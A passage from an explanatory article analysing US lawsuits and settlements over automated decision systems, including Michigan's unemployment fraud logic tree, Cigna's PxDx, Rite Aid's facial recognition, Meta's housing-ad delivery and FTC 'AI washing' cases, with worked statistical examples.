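Another group of about 28,000 findings had involved staff as well as software, according to Government Technology. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had reversed about 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year. This suggests that human involvement helped, but the comparison is weak because staff may have handled different kinds of cases. It also means that almost half the findings were wrong even when people took part.

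By August 2017 the agency had reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which people had not appealed a fraud penalty. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that the agency reversed about 44,000 of them and was refunding $20.8 million.

Lawsuits produced a far more detailed account of how this happened than the settlements did. The state settled one federal case in February 2017. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) explains that the agreement formalized practices the agency had adopted after it switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. Someone who read only the terms might have thought the lawsuit ended those decisions.

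Another group of claimants kept litigating, and the evidence they gathered appears in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that he had advised against the fraud decision trees and that his advice "went unheeded". The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, ordered staff to turn off the automatic decisions because employees had warned that the system was finding fraud too often. Weeks later, a US Department of Labor official told her that an automated system may not make such decisions at all. She replied that staff had searched the federal rules and found no such limit. The department formally found a violation that November.

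This account still carries less weight than findings from a trial, because it comes from a ruling on whether the evidence justified one. The judge had to read disputed evidence in favour of whichever side opposed the request for judgment. He allowed the claims against Geskey and Moffett-Massey to proceed, but the Sixth Circuit later ended them. It held that the law had not clearly established that the questionnaires and notices were inadequate for these four claimants, who had each received notice before losing any money. It did not decide whether the forms were constitutional or whether the logic tree worked. Recording the outcome only as a win for the officials would therefore leave out the 44,000 reversals.

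The state also agreed to a $20 million settlement, reported in January 2024. A University of Michigan Ford School brief (2024) cites a report on the payments with a headline blaming "Faulty AI". But nothing in the court's description of the logic tree suggests a model that learned to recognise fraud.

### Cigna's claim matching

The US health insurer Cigna has faced similar accusations over a program called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The program checks whether a patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the treatment justified. If it is not, the claim can go to a company doctor for denial. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors were signing these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. They had reportedly denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

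Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California that year. In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, they allege that the company denied claims without the individual medical review it owed them. Cigna disputes this and describes PxDx as a simple sorting tool that helps it pay doctors faster. It also points out that the check happens after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from receiving care, though a patient may still be left with the bill.

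In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims and let others go forward. That early ruling did not establish how the doctors had used the program. The program's table of matching codes is a set of hard-coded rules, although the case has often appeared in discussions of AI in health insurance. The central allegation is that doctors did not check the results.

### How written rules go wrong

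A rule can cause harm while working exactly as its author intended. If the EEOC was right about iTutorGroup, the software followed its instructions and would have passed an engineer's test for bugs. A lawyer who saw the two age limits would have quickly spotted the problem. Companies that test software only for errors will miss unlawful criteria of this kind.

Bad proxies are harder to judge by reading the rule. Michigan's staff could see that an unreturned form led to a fraud finding, but they needed a little data to learn how often people who ignored the form were innocent. The agency could have carefully checked ten randomly chosen cases in the first month. If 93% of the findings were wrong, that check would have had a more than 99.99% chance of finding at least five false accusations.

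Someone who reads the rule carefully can still miss a matching error. Checking whether a person earned wages in a week when they claimed benefits is sensible. Marcus's employer correctly reported his wages, and he correctly reported his unemployment. But the agency compared quarterly wages with weekly benefits, and a reviewer would have needed to know where both numbers came from to notice the error. PxDx could go wrong in a related way if a doctor had a good medical reason for a test but the patient's diagnosis was not on the list.

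These cases give reason to doubt that human review, the usual remedy, works unless the reviewer has the time and information to disagree with the software. An Earnest employee who cannot see why a model declined an application cannot correct the decision, and a Cigna doctor could hardly have assessed a patient in 1.2 seconds. More discretion does not solve the problem either, since Earnest's underwriters had plenty and allegedly treated similar applicants differently. Someone therefore has to check the reviewers' decisions too.

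### The argument that technique does not matter

Many lawyers would say the distinction in this section doesn't matter. Pincus lost the same job whether a line of code or a neural network rejected her. Burrows said in 2022 that an employer is still responsible "even when technology automates the discrimination". Seyfarth, which advises employers, agrees that "The technology forced me to discriminate" will never work as a defence, and applies the same principle to a recruiter who filters a spreadsheet. The Massachusetts attorney general advised companies in 2024 that existing consumer protection and discrimination laws cover AI as they cover anything else.

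For assigning responsibility, it is right to treat rules people wrote and learned models alike. If the law applied only to learned models, companies could escape it by writing their prejudices as rules. Victims seldom know what kind of software was used, so they should not have to prove it before they can complain. The broad definition in the Earnest assurance makes sense for the same reason. Some lessons also apply to every kind of system. Michigan's officials ignored internal warnings and accused thousands of people before checking a sample, and they could have made both mistakes with a learned model.

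But someone asking how AI fails is asking about causes, and the causes differ. iTutorGroup could stop its alleged discrimination by deleting two age limits, whereas Dana's third lender deleted an input and still turned her down. The cases also support different predictions. A lender that replaces a scorecard with a learned model no longer has to worry about badly chosen weights, but it takes on new risks, such as copying past prejudice or performing poorly on people unlike those in the training data. Neither iTutorGroup nor MiDAS offers evidence about how common those failures are.

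The technique behind a hiring tool may not affect whether discrimination is illegal, but it affects what a plaintiff can prove. A rule that rejects women at 55 is strong evidence of intent, because somebody had to write it. A learned model can disadvantage older people without anyone intending it, so the plaintiff will usually need to rely on disparate impact. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) advises employers that they need not worry about the EEOC bringing disparate impact claims over hiring technology, although private plaintiffs and some states still can. The EEOC gives priority to charges of intentional discrimination that mention AI. If that policy continues, the agency's future "AI" cases are more likely to involve deliberately written rules than models with unintended bias.

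## Cases where a learned model failed

An engineer could have found iTutorGroup's alleged age limits by reading the program. Nobody can find the criteria this way in software that recognises faces or predicts who will click on an advertisement, because its makers fitted it to examples instead of writing the criteria down. US agencies have settled two cases over such software that left a fairly detailed record, one against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and one against Meta.

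### Rite Aid's watchlist

Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. In December 2023, the FTC sued and simultaneously announced a settlement. The alleged conduct ran from 2012 to 2020, according to ABC7's *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores*. The article also quotes the company's reply, "We fundamentally disagree with the facial recognition allegations".

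Rite Aid worked with two companies to build a watchlist of faces, with names and any criminal background information it had. The FTC (2023) alleged that the list held tens of thousands of images, many of them poor in quality and taken from security cameras, employees' phones and even news stories. The trade magazine SDM, citing the complaint, reported that Rite Aid told staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible".

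A facial recognition model turns each face into a list of numbers. Engineers train the model until photos of the same person produce similar lists and photos of different people do not. In a store, the software compares each shopper's numbers with those on the watchlist and sends an alert if any pair is closer than a threshold that someone has to set. A blurred photo lacks the details that separate one person from another, so its numbers may be close to those of many strangers.

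Rite Aid's alerts reached employees by email or phone notification. Some included instructions to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused, according to the FTC. Employees allegedly followed and searched customers and banned them from stores. CBS News describes one case from the complaint in which a worker stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

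According to the complaint, one enrolled image set off more than 900 alerts over five days in more than 130 stores from New York to Seattle. One person could not have made all those visits, so nearly all the alerts must have been wrong.

Rite Aid's push for more enrolments could have made its system much less reliable even if the matching was excellent. In an invented example, a model wrongly links a shopper to an enrolled image once in every million comparisons. With 20,000 images on the watchlist, each shopper has about a 2% chance of causing a false alert, so a store with 1,000 shoppers a day gets about 20 false alerts daily. If one person who is on the list comes in each day and the model has a 90% chance of recognising them, only about 4% of alerts are correct. Cutting the list to 5,000 images would reduce false alerts to about five a day without any change to the model.

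At the same error rate, a single image should cause about one false alert per million shoppers, and 200 such stores would see a million shoppers in five days. Rite Aid's image caused more than 900 false alerts. Such a large excess suggests a problem with that photo, although a badly chosen threshold could have made it worse. If most of the other images had also caused hundreds of alerts, the model would be the more likely cause, but one example isn't enough to tell.

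The FTC mainly blamed Rite Aid. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023), the FTC alleged that the company failed to take reasonable steps to keep out poor images, train the employees who acted on alerts, or test accuracy once the system was running. Rite Aid also allegedly did not ask either vendor how extensively it had tested the technology, although a vendor had warned Rite Aid about photo quality.

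People also decided where to install the cameras. According to the complaint's figures, as quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, about 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas. Stores there were therefore about six times as likely to have the system (0.6 ÷ 0.2, divided by 0.4 ÷ 0.8). Shoppers in those areas would have faced more false accusations even if the model had been equally accurate for everyone.

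The FTC alleged that false matches were also more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly White ones. The model may have been worse at telling Black and Asian faces apart, a known weakness of some facial recognition systems. But the FTC compared stores by neighbourhood, not shoppers by race, and poor lighting or worse enrolment photos in some stores could produce the same pattern.

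The FTC counted thousands of false matches but could not give a false-positive rate, because Rite Aid had no procedure for tracking how often its alerts were wrong. As with Michigan's fraud findings, the share of alerts that were wrong could be very different from the share of shoppers wrongly flagged, and neither can be calculated from the count alone. How often the system missed people on the watchlist is even harder to recover, since nobody recorded who walked past undetected. To calculate error rates by race, investigators would also have needed to know each shopper's race.

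A federal judge entered the settlement in February 2024. It bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years, and the FTC says it also requires safeguards for other automated systems that use biometric information. The ban protects shoppers, but it also rules out a later test of whether clearer photos and a shorter watchlist would have fixed the problem.

### How Meta's housing advertisements became skewed

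The Justice Department's case against Meta produced many more measurements. The department filed the lawsuit and the settlement on the same day in June 2022, so no court tested the allegations, and Meta denied them in the *Settlement Agreement* (2022). Some allegations concerned tools that let advertisers exclude people by characteristics such as religion or disability. Others concerned ads that reached a skewed audience even though the advertiser had not asked for one.

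An advertiser chooses who is eligible to see an ad, for example adults who live near an apartment building. The budget seldom covers all of them, so Meta's software holds an automatic auction whenever it has space to fill on someone's screen. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta’s Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

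total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is a learned model's prediction of how likely the user is to click on the ad or do whatever else the advertiser wants.

Suppose a landlord bids $10 per click for an apartment ad, and the model predicts that 3% of eligible men and 2% of eligible women would click. If the ad's quality adds 5 cents, its total value is 35 cents for a man and 25 cents for a woman. A shoe ad worth 30 cents is competing for the same space, so every man sees the apartment ad and every woman sees the shoe ad. The landlord wanted to reach both, and no engineer wrote a rule about sex, but the auction excluded every woman because of a difference of one percentage point. Real auctions have many competitors and predictions vary from person to person, so the skew is usually less extreme.

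Old data can prolong such a skew. In its complaint against Meta, the government argued that people whom advertisers had excluded from housing ads before 2019 never had a chance to click on those ads. A model trained on data from those years would probably predict low interest from the missing clicks and keep showing these people fewer housing ads after the exclusions ended.

Removing sex from the inputs may not help much either. The complaint cites a test of a tool that found new users similar to an advertiser's existing customers. When the existing customers were all men, the original version delivered the ad to an audience that was 99% male. Facebook later released a version that did not use sex as an input, but its audience was still more than 95% male. As with Dana's college, other information about users largely substituted for the input the company had removed. The government alleged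 that employees recognised this weakness in 2018.

The government also ran its own test in two neighbouring towns in New York, one more than 60% Black and the other more than 90% White. It placed over 150 ads for homes there and aimed them at equal numbers of Black and White users with similar incomes, ages and sex ratios. Facebook showed the ads more than 80,000 times. Ads for the mostly White town went disproportionately to White users, and ads for the mostly Black town to Black users. Further tests indicated that users' expressed interest in either town did not explain the difference.

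This experiment is well designed, but the complaint describes the gap only as "substantial and highly statistically significant". If the 80,000 displays were independent, even a split of 51% to 49% would be more than five standard errors from equal. They were not fully independent, since some users probably saw several. Readers therefore have good reason to believe there was a skew, but have to take the government's word that it was large.

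### The variance reduction system

The software that Meta agreed to build for housing ads is called the "variance reduction system". Variance here does not have its usual statistical meaning. It measures how far the audience that saw an ad differed from the audience that was eligible to see it:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 40% of an ad's displays, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%), or 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of the displays from men to women to remove it. People who often see ads on Meta's platforms count more toward the eligible shares.

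Users report their own sex, but Meta has to estimate their race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Census data provide the share of people with each surname who belong to each racial group, and show where each group lives. The method multiplies the two:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

For example, suppose 50% of people with a certain surname are Black, 45% are White and 5% belong to other groups. Suppose also that one ZIP code is home to four of every 100,000 Black Americans but only one of every 100,000 people in each other group. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its ZIP code figure gives 2.0, 0.45 and 0.05. The Black product is 80% of the total, so someone there with that surname has an 80% chance of being Black. In a ZIP code with the Black and White figures swapped, someone with the same surname has a 77% chance of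 being White. Meta assigns a race when the probability passes 50%, so it would count everyone with that surname in the first ZIP code as Black and be wrong about one in five of them.

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, by Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues at Meta (2023), describes how the system works. While an ad is running, the software repeatedly measures the variance, adding random noise to protect users' privacy. If too few of the displays have gone to women, a second learned model tries to identify users who will help correct this. It uses a numerical summary of each user's behaviour and does not receive any individual's sex or race. The system then raises the landlord's bid for those users and can lower it for others. Separate models handle sex and race, and when they disagree the system takes the more cautious option.

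Meta used a second learned model to correct the first, and it worked less well in use than in simulation. In simulations, the best version reduced the number of ads with a variance above 10% by 92% for sex and 68% for race. In a two-week trial on real users, the reductions were 76% and 54%.

### The compliance reports

The settlement set targets for the share of housing ads with a variance within 10% or 5%. Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and paid with the Justice Department's consent, checked the results every four months. The table gives the figures for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

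| Measure | Target, ads with 300 or more displays | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 displays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, and by a wider margin than before. In the last four months of 2023, 81.3% of ads displayed at least 300 times had been within the 10% limit for race and 58.8% within the 5% limit, according to Guidehouse.

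The complaint did not quantify the original problem, but these results allow a rough estimate. In mid-2024, 16.2% of ads were over the 10% limit for race. If the system was still preventing 54% of such cases, as in Meta's trial, about 35% of ads would have been over the limit without it. The same calculation gives about 27% for sex. Meta may have changed the system since the trial, so the true figures could be quite different.

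Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but the match is only limited reassurance because Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied for each ad. Guidehouse also ran invented user data through Meta's method for estimating race and got almost the same counts as with its own version. It then tested the effect of raising the threshold for assigning a race from 50% to 60%. Among ads with at least 300 displays, the share within the 10% limit rose by 1.9 percentage points and the share within the 5% limit fell by the same amount. Meta had passed on race in late 2023 by only 1.2 and 2.0 points, so changing the threshold shifted the results by about as much as those margins.

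The only fully independent test came from Imana and colleagues, who had no access to Meta's data. They bought pairs of identical ads for things they expected to attract skewed audiences, such as golf and hair care. They then declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched the system on. In all 18 comparisons, the variance by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In 15 of them, the system brought it below 5%.

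One weakness in the study makes the system look better. The researchers could not see the eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads that ran with the system on. Those ads were bound to look fairly close to a target calculated from their own average. Still, ads that differed this much reached similar audiences, which would not have happened if the system had done nothing.

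On average, the ads reached 9.8% fewer people with the system on, and advertisers paid 12% more for each person reached. Imana and colleagues found that dividing an ad's budget between groups could reach more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system, so the extra expense came from Meta's design.

The targets are weaker than they look, partly because they count displays rather than people. Showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as equal if the eligible audience is half female. The targets also give a small ad the same weight as a large one. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all displays. Meta could in principle have met its 81% target for race while leaving most displays of housing ads uncorrected, although the researchers did not show that it did.

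An ad can also meet one of the limits while excluding an entire group. Suppose the eligible audience is 60% White, 20% Hispanic, 10% Black and 10% other, and White users receive every display that should have gone to Black users. The variance is ½ × (10% + 10%), or 10%, so the ad meets the looser limit even though no Black user saw it. It would fail the 5% limit, but Meta had to meet that limit for only 56.8% of ads with at least 300 displays.

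Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced plans to extend the system beyond housing, and the system later covered job and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets. When Imana and colleagues declared their hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, Black users received 55–60% of the displays. That share was 43–44% when the researchers declared it as a housing ad and 60–65% with the system off. They tested only one ad this way, but the result suggests that Meta corrected job and credit ads much less than the housing ads that Guidehouse was checking.

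The Justice Department said court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. Unless the two sides extended the agreement, it no longer requires Meta to run the system or report results. The department's web page on the case lists five of Guidehouse's reports and shows no update since January 2025. The latest of those reports covers the period to August 2024, so there are no published figures for the last 22 months of the term.

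### SafeRent's tenant score

SafeRent sells landlords a score for each rental applicant. In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, a class action filed in Massachusetts federal court in 2022, renters alleged that the score discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers. A voucher is a public subsidy that pays part of a tenant's rent directly to the landlord. The plaintiffs said the score relied on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, and did not account for the vouchers.

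SafeRent denied wrongdoing and settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million. It agreed that for five years it would not give landlords scores for voucher holders unless an independent organisation had validated the score.

If the plaintiffs were right, the score could mislead a landlord. Suppose Rosa's rent is $1,600 a month and her voucher covers $1,200 of it. She pays only $400, but a score calculated without the voucher is the same as if she owed the full amount. Her old credit card debt may be a poor predictor of whether the landlord will receive the rent.

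SafeRent could have made this mistake whether it chose the score's weights by hand or trained a model on past tenants. A person choosing weights could have forgotten about vouchers or decided to leave them out, and a model would make the same mistake if its training data did not record who had a voucher. The agreed changes fit both explanations, because a company can withhold or validate any kind of score. They do suggest that SafeRent, or the landlords who use its scores, can tell which applicants have vouchers, since otherwise the company could not carry out the agreement.

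Even with the full formula, an outsider might not be able to tell whether SafeRent's score is a learned model. Credit companies often fit a simple scorecard to past repayment records and then round the weights. The result can look exactly like the score at Dana's second lender, and an employee could calculate it by hand, but it is still a learned model because the weights came from data. The outsider would also need to know how SafeRent chose its weights.

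### Recognising learned behaviour from outside

Regulators and researchers often ask for error rates by group, which are essential for judging how much harm a system does but are poor evidence of how it works. iTutorGroup's alleged age limits would have rejected every woman over 55, a larger gap than most learned models produce. A gap between groups is more informative if it remains after the company removes the characteristic behind it, as with the 95% male audience, since Facebook had already stopped using sex as an input. A hand-written rule can also rely on a proxy, as Earnest's college variable allegedly did, but a reader of that rule could see the proxy. In Facebook's tool, the information about sex was spread across many kinds of user data.

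Dependence on training data is stronger evidence. If engineers retrain the same program on different records and its decisions change, the data caused the difference. The government's argument about clicks from before 2019 concerned this kind of dependence, but the complaint includes no experiment that tested it. Meta could have tested it by deleting the old clicks, retraining the model and comparing the audiences.

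An output that nobody specified can also be a sign of a learned model, though ordinary programs produce surprises too. Michigan did not intend to accuse Marcus of fraud for failing to return a form after he had found a new job, but an engineer with the MiDAS program could trace his case from one condition to the next and find the step that went wrong. For each of Rite Aid's 900 alerts, the same engineer would find only that two lists of numbers were close together. Similarly, no programmer wrote the sentences in Character.AI's conversations or individually chose the changing labels in Uber's crash.

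A settlement could state in one sentence who or what set the system's weights, and from which data, so that outsiders don't have to work it out. A company could usually provide that information without revealing the weights.

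## Cases about false claims for AI

An agency that accuses a company of exaggerating what its AI can do needs the advertisement and must show that the company had too little evidence for its claims. It can often do this without learning how the software works. The case against Meta was harder, because the government had to place more than 150 ads and measure who saw them to show that Meta's software skewed the audience for housing ads.

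### Deception without a faulty model

The FTC Act's ban on deception covers claims a company makes without a reasonable basis, even if nobody has shown them to be false, as Atleson (2025) explains in *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's 'AI Washing' Cases*. Atleson led the FTC's case against the scanner company Evolv and now works for the law firm DLA Piper.

Suppose Dana's third lender advertises that its model predicts defaults with 95% accuracy. The FTC asks for the test behind the figure, but the lender has never run one. The advertisement was deceptive even if someone tests the model the next day and finds it 97% accurate. The agency doesn't have to find out what data the model learned from or why it turned Dana down. A settlement would be fair evidence that the lender had no test, but it would reveal almost nothing about the model.

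The FTC needs a claim to challenge, which also influences which companies it pursues. A broad promise to raise productivity may count as puffery, Atleson notes, while a specific figure invites a request for proof. A company that advertises "98% accurate" is therefore an easier target than one that advertises "amazingly accurate", even if the second company's product is worse.

The FTC has also proposed treating some model behavior as a matter of disclosure. Everything PR News' *What Is Operation AI Comply?* (2026) describes a draft policy statement from July 2026. Under the draft, a company that steers an AI system's answers toward goals users did not ask for could be deceiving them if it does not tell them.

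### Products with little or no AI

Some of these cases contain no evidence about how AI performs because the product used hardly any AI. The SEC's first AI-washing cases, in 2024, were against investment advisers (Fleischaker, 2026, *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*). One of them, Delphia, had said that its AI used clients' own data, such as their spending and social media activity, to help choose investments. According to the SEC's order, it had not used the data that way. Delphia paid $225,000 and neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC objected that the promised analysis never took place, so the order is not an example of AI investing badly.

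The FTC made a similar allegation in May 2026 against CMG Media and two smaller marketing firms, which sold advertising based on "Active Listening". DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) summarises the complaints, which allege that the firms told small businesses an AI tool picked up relevant conversations from smart devices, with the owners' consent, and used them to target ads. The FTC says there was no such tool and no voice data, and that the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The firms agreed to proposed orders that would require them to pay $930,000 in total.

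The case against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, is a criminal prosecution rather than a settlement. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged him with defrauding investors by telling them that AI completed customers' purchases. The indictment alleges that the software completed practically none of them by itself and that contractors in the Philippines did the work by hand. An indictment is only an accusation, which prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt to win a conviction. If the allegations are true, Nate probably could not automate online shopping at a reasonable cost, but the case does not show how often the software would have bought the wrong thing, because people made the purchases.

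### Products sold without adequate tests

DoNotPay had a working product, which it called "the world's first robot lawyer" and sold to subscribers for $36 every two months. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, lists features that supposedly wrote "ironclad" demand letters and prepared small-claims lawsuits. DoNotPay's website also displayed praise that it attributed to the Los Angeles Times, but the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site the newspaper ran for young people.

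According to the complaint, when an assault victim selected "Sue Now", the chatbot asked for a short phrase about the incident, then for any further questions or concerns. It answered whatever the person typed next with the same irrelevant message about updating their profile. The service then produced a half-page letter that demanded money and included the short phrase.

DoNotPay built the service from a language model, chatbot software and a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT. The FTC alleged that the company had not trained any of these on a comprehensive, current body of law, had never tested whether the legal features worked like a human lawyer, and had not employed or hired lawyers to check their quality. The most detailed failure in the complaint, an identical reply to every question, looks like the output of a fixed script, so it was probably a failure of ordinary code, even though the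 product also used learned models.

In one count of the complaint, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay's comparison with a human lawyer was false, misleading "or" unsubstantiated. That wording meant the FTC did not have to establish how good the documents were, so the count may show only a failure to test. The other count is evidence that a tool failed, because the FTC alleged that it could not check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only an email address, as DoNotPay had advertised.

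DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The FTC approved the final order 5–0 in January 2025. The company admitted no liability and said the complaint concerned "a few hundred customers" and services it had discontinued, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

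The case against Evolv contains more evidence about performance. Evolv sells walk-through scanners that use electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of hidden objects. More than 800 schools had them. According to the FTC, the company claimed that AI let the scanners detect all weapons while ignoring harmless belongings, and that they cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

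A scanner that reacts to more objects will usually catch more knives but also flag more laptops, so one setting can hardly satisfy both of Evolv's promises. The 50% figure could be the share of harmless people stopped or, like Michigan's 93%, the share of alarms that were wrong. A school of 1,000 students would have to search about 500 of them every morning in the first case, and possibly far fewer in the second. A school district in Rockford, Illinois, told NBC Chicago that its scanners had found five knives and repeatedly reacted to harmless devices such as laptops. This shows that the scanners can detect some weapons, but nobody knows how many knives they missed.

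Evolv had also advertised a test by "a trusted, fully independent third party". Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, summarises the allegation that Evolv helped design the test and worked with the testers to remove negative results from their report. This allegation is a reason for caution when using a company's published test to fill the gaps in a settlement.

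Evolv settled without paying anything, and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. In the order, filed with the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv agreed to let some schools cancel their contracts and to hold reliable test evidence for future claims. The order does not require it to publish that evidence. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* reported Evolv's statement that the FTC "did not challenge the core efficacy" of its products. The order contains no finding on efficacy, but Evolv's description is hard to reconcile with the complaint, which, in Ferguson's summary, alleged that the scanners failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings.

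Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The company claimed the tool was more than 98% accurate on all kinds of text, but testing on nonacademic text found an accuracy of about 53%, according to Atleson. The FTC said the underlying model was tuned for academic writing, Everything PR News reports. The final order, from August 2025, required Workado to have evidence for its accuracy claims and to notify users.

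Of these three products, Workado's is the most useful example for someone studying learned models, because the FTC's case included both a measured failure and a plausible cause. A model that performs well on the kind of data it learned from can perform badly on other data. The 53% score doesn't distinguish between missed AI texts and false accusations. If people wrote half of the test texts and AI wrote the other half, a detector that never accuses a human writer but catches only 6% of AI texts would score 53%. So would one that catches every AI text but falsely accuses 94% of human writers, which students would find much worse.

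### Pieces Technologies and its hallucination rate

In September 2024, Texas settled a case over a much more ambitious accuracy claim. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells generative AI that summarises hospital patients' conditions and treatment for the staff looking after them. Such software sometimes "hallucinates", meaning it produces false or misleading statements. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The two limits are equal, so a hospital could not tell what they meant without knowing how Pieces defined "critical" and "severe".

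The Texas Attorney General (2024) said in a press release announcing the agreement that investigators found the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived hospitals". Elsewhere, the release says without hedging that they found Pieces had made deceptive claims. The state also hedged its legal claim, alleging that the company's statements "may have violated" the law, as Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* notes. No court weighed the evidence, so the investigators' findings are allegations.

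Pieces objected publicly within a day. In a statement quoted by Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its hallucination rate and said the press release misrepresented the agreement. The company said that the agreement did not mention the safety of its products and that there was no evidence of risk to the public. It said the agreement concerned only how it reported hallucinations under a classification system it had developed because the industry had no standard one.

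The objection about safety is weaker than it sounds, because the agreement imposes a safety duty whether or not it uses the word "safety". WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) explains that Pieces must disclose known risks to patients, including the risk of physical injury from inaccurate output. But the press release does overstate what the agreement requires on accuracy. It says that Pieces agreed to "accurately disclose the extent of its products' accuracy", which sounds like a promise to publish a correct rate. According to WilmerHale, Pieces has to explain what a metric means and how it was calculated only if it uses that metric in its marketing, and even then it can instead hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim.

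The settlement gives no corrected rate. The true figure could have been 1 in 50,000, 1 in 500 or, if Pieces was right, below 1 in 100,000. "Likely inaccurate" could also mean that the company had not checked enough summaries to know. The settlement imposed no financial penalty, which might have indicated how serious the state thought the problem was.

### How many summaries Pieces would have to check

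Suppose the true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 and doctors check n randomly chosen summaries without missing any errors. The chance that they find no severe hallucinations is

(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

To support the claim with 95% confidence, the company needs this chance to be no more than 5%. Otherwise a product that just fails to meet the advertised standard could too easily pass by luck. Solving for n gives

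n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 1/100,000) ≈ 299,600

So Pieces would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. If the doctors found one, the required total would rise to about 474,000. If they checked 3,000 summaries and found none, the company could say with the same confidence only that the rate was below about 1 in 1,000.

Pieces had recently announced that it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough to choose from. But reading 300,000 of them at five minutes each would take a doctor 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work.

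A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company selected summaries at random and used another AI system to compare them with the medical records. Doctors then reviewed only the summaries that the system flagged. This is a sensible way to save time, but doctors never see the severe hallucinations that the system misses, so the rate doesn't include them. If the system catches 80% of severe hallucinations, the company needs 375,000 summaries with no confirmed errors to support its claimed rate, or 600,000 if the system catches half.

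Pieces would also have to measure how many errors its checking system misses. At the advertised rate, 300,000 summaries would contain at most about three severe hallucinations, far too few for a test, so the company would probably have to plant false statements and count how many the system found. The spokesperson said Pieces gave Texas "extensive" documents about its classification system and calculations. Neither the state's announcement nor the company's reply includes the number of summaries Pieces had checked or the number of errors its checking system missed. Readers could have used those two numbers to judge the claim without seeing the model or any patient's records.

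### Thirteen FTC cases

Several lawyers and journalists have counted the FTC's AI cases and reached 13, though their counts cover different periods. In August 2025, Atleson counted at least 13 cases since 2023 over claims about AI or other automated tools. In May 2026, DLA Piper called the CMG action the thirteenth AI-washing case since 2024. That August, Nair (2026), in *The FTC Has Policed 13 AI Cases. None Target Agent Behavior*, counted at least 13 since Operation AI Comply began in September 2024 and said they all concerned deceptive marketing.

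We can check this by listing the cases. The FTC's announcement of Operation AI Comply names five, and FTC (2025), the agency's later summary of its AI work, adds Evolv and the facial recognition company IntelliVision. Atleson also discusses Workado and the web accessibility software company accessiBe. State of AI, a less reliable tracking site, adds Click Profit. Growth Cave, Air AI and CMG bring the total to 13.

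| What the FTC mainly challenged | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
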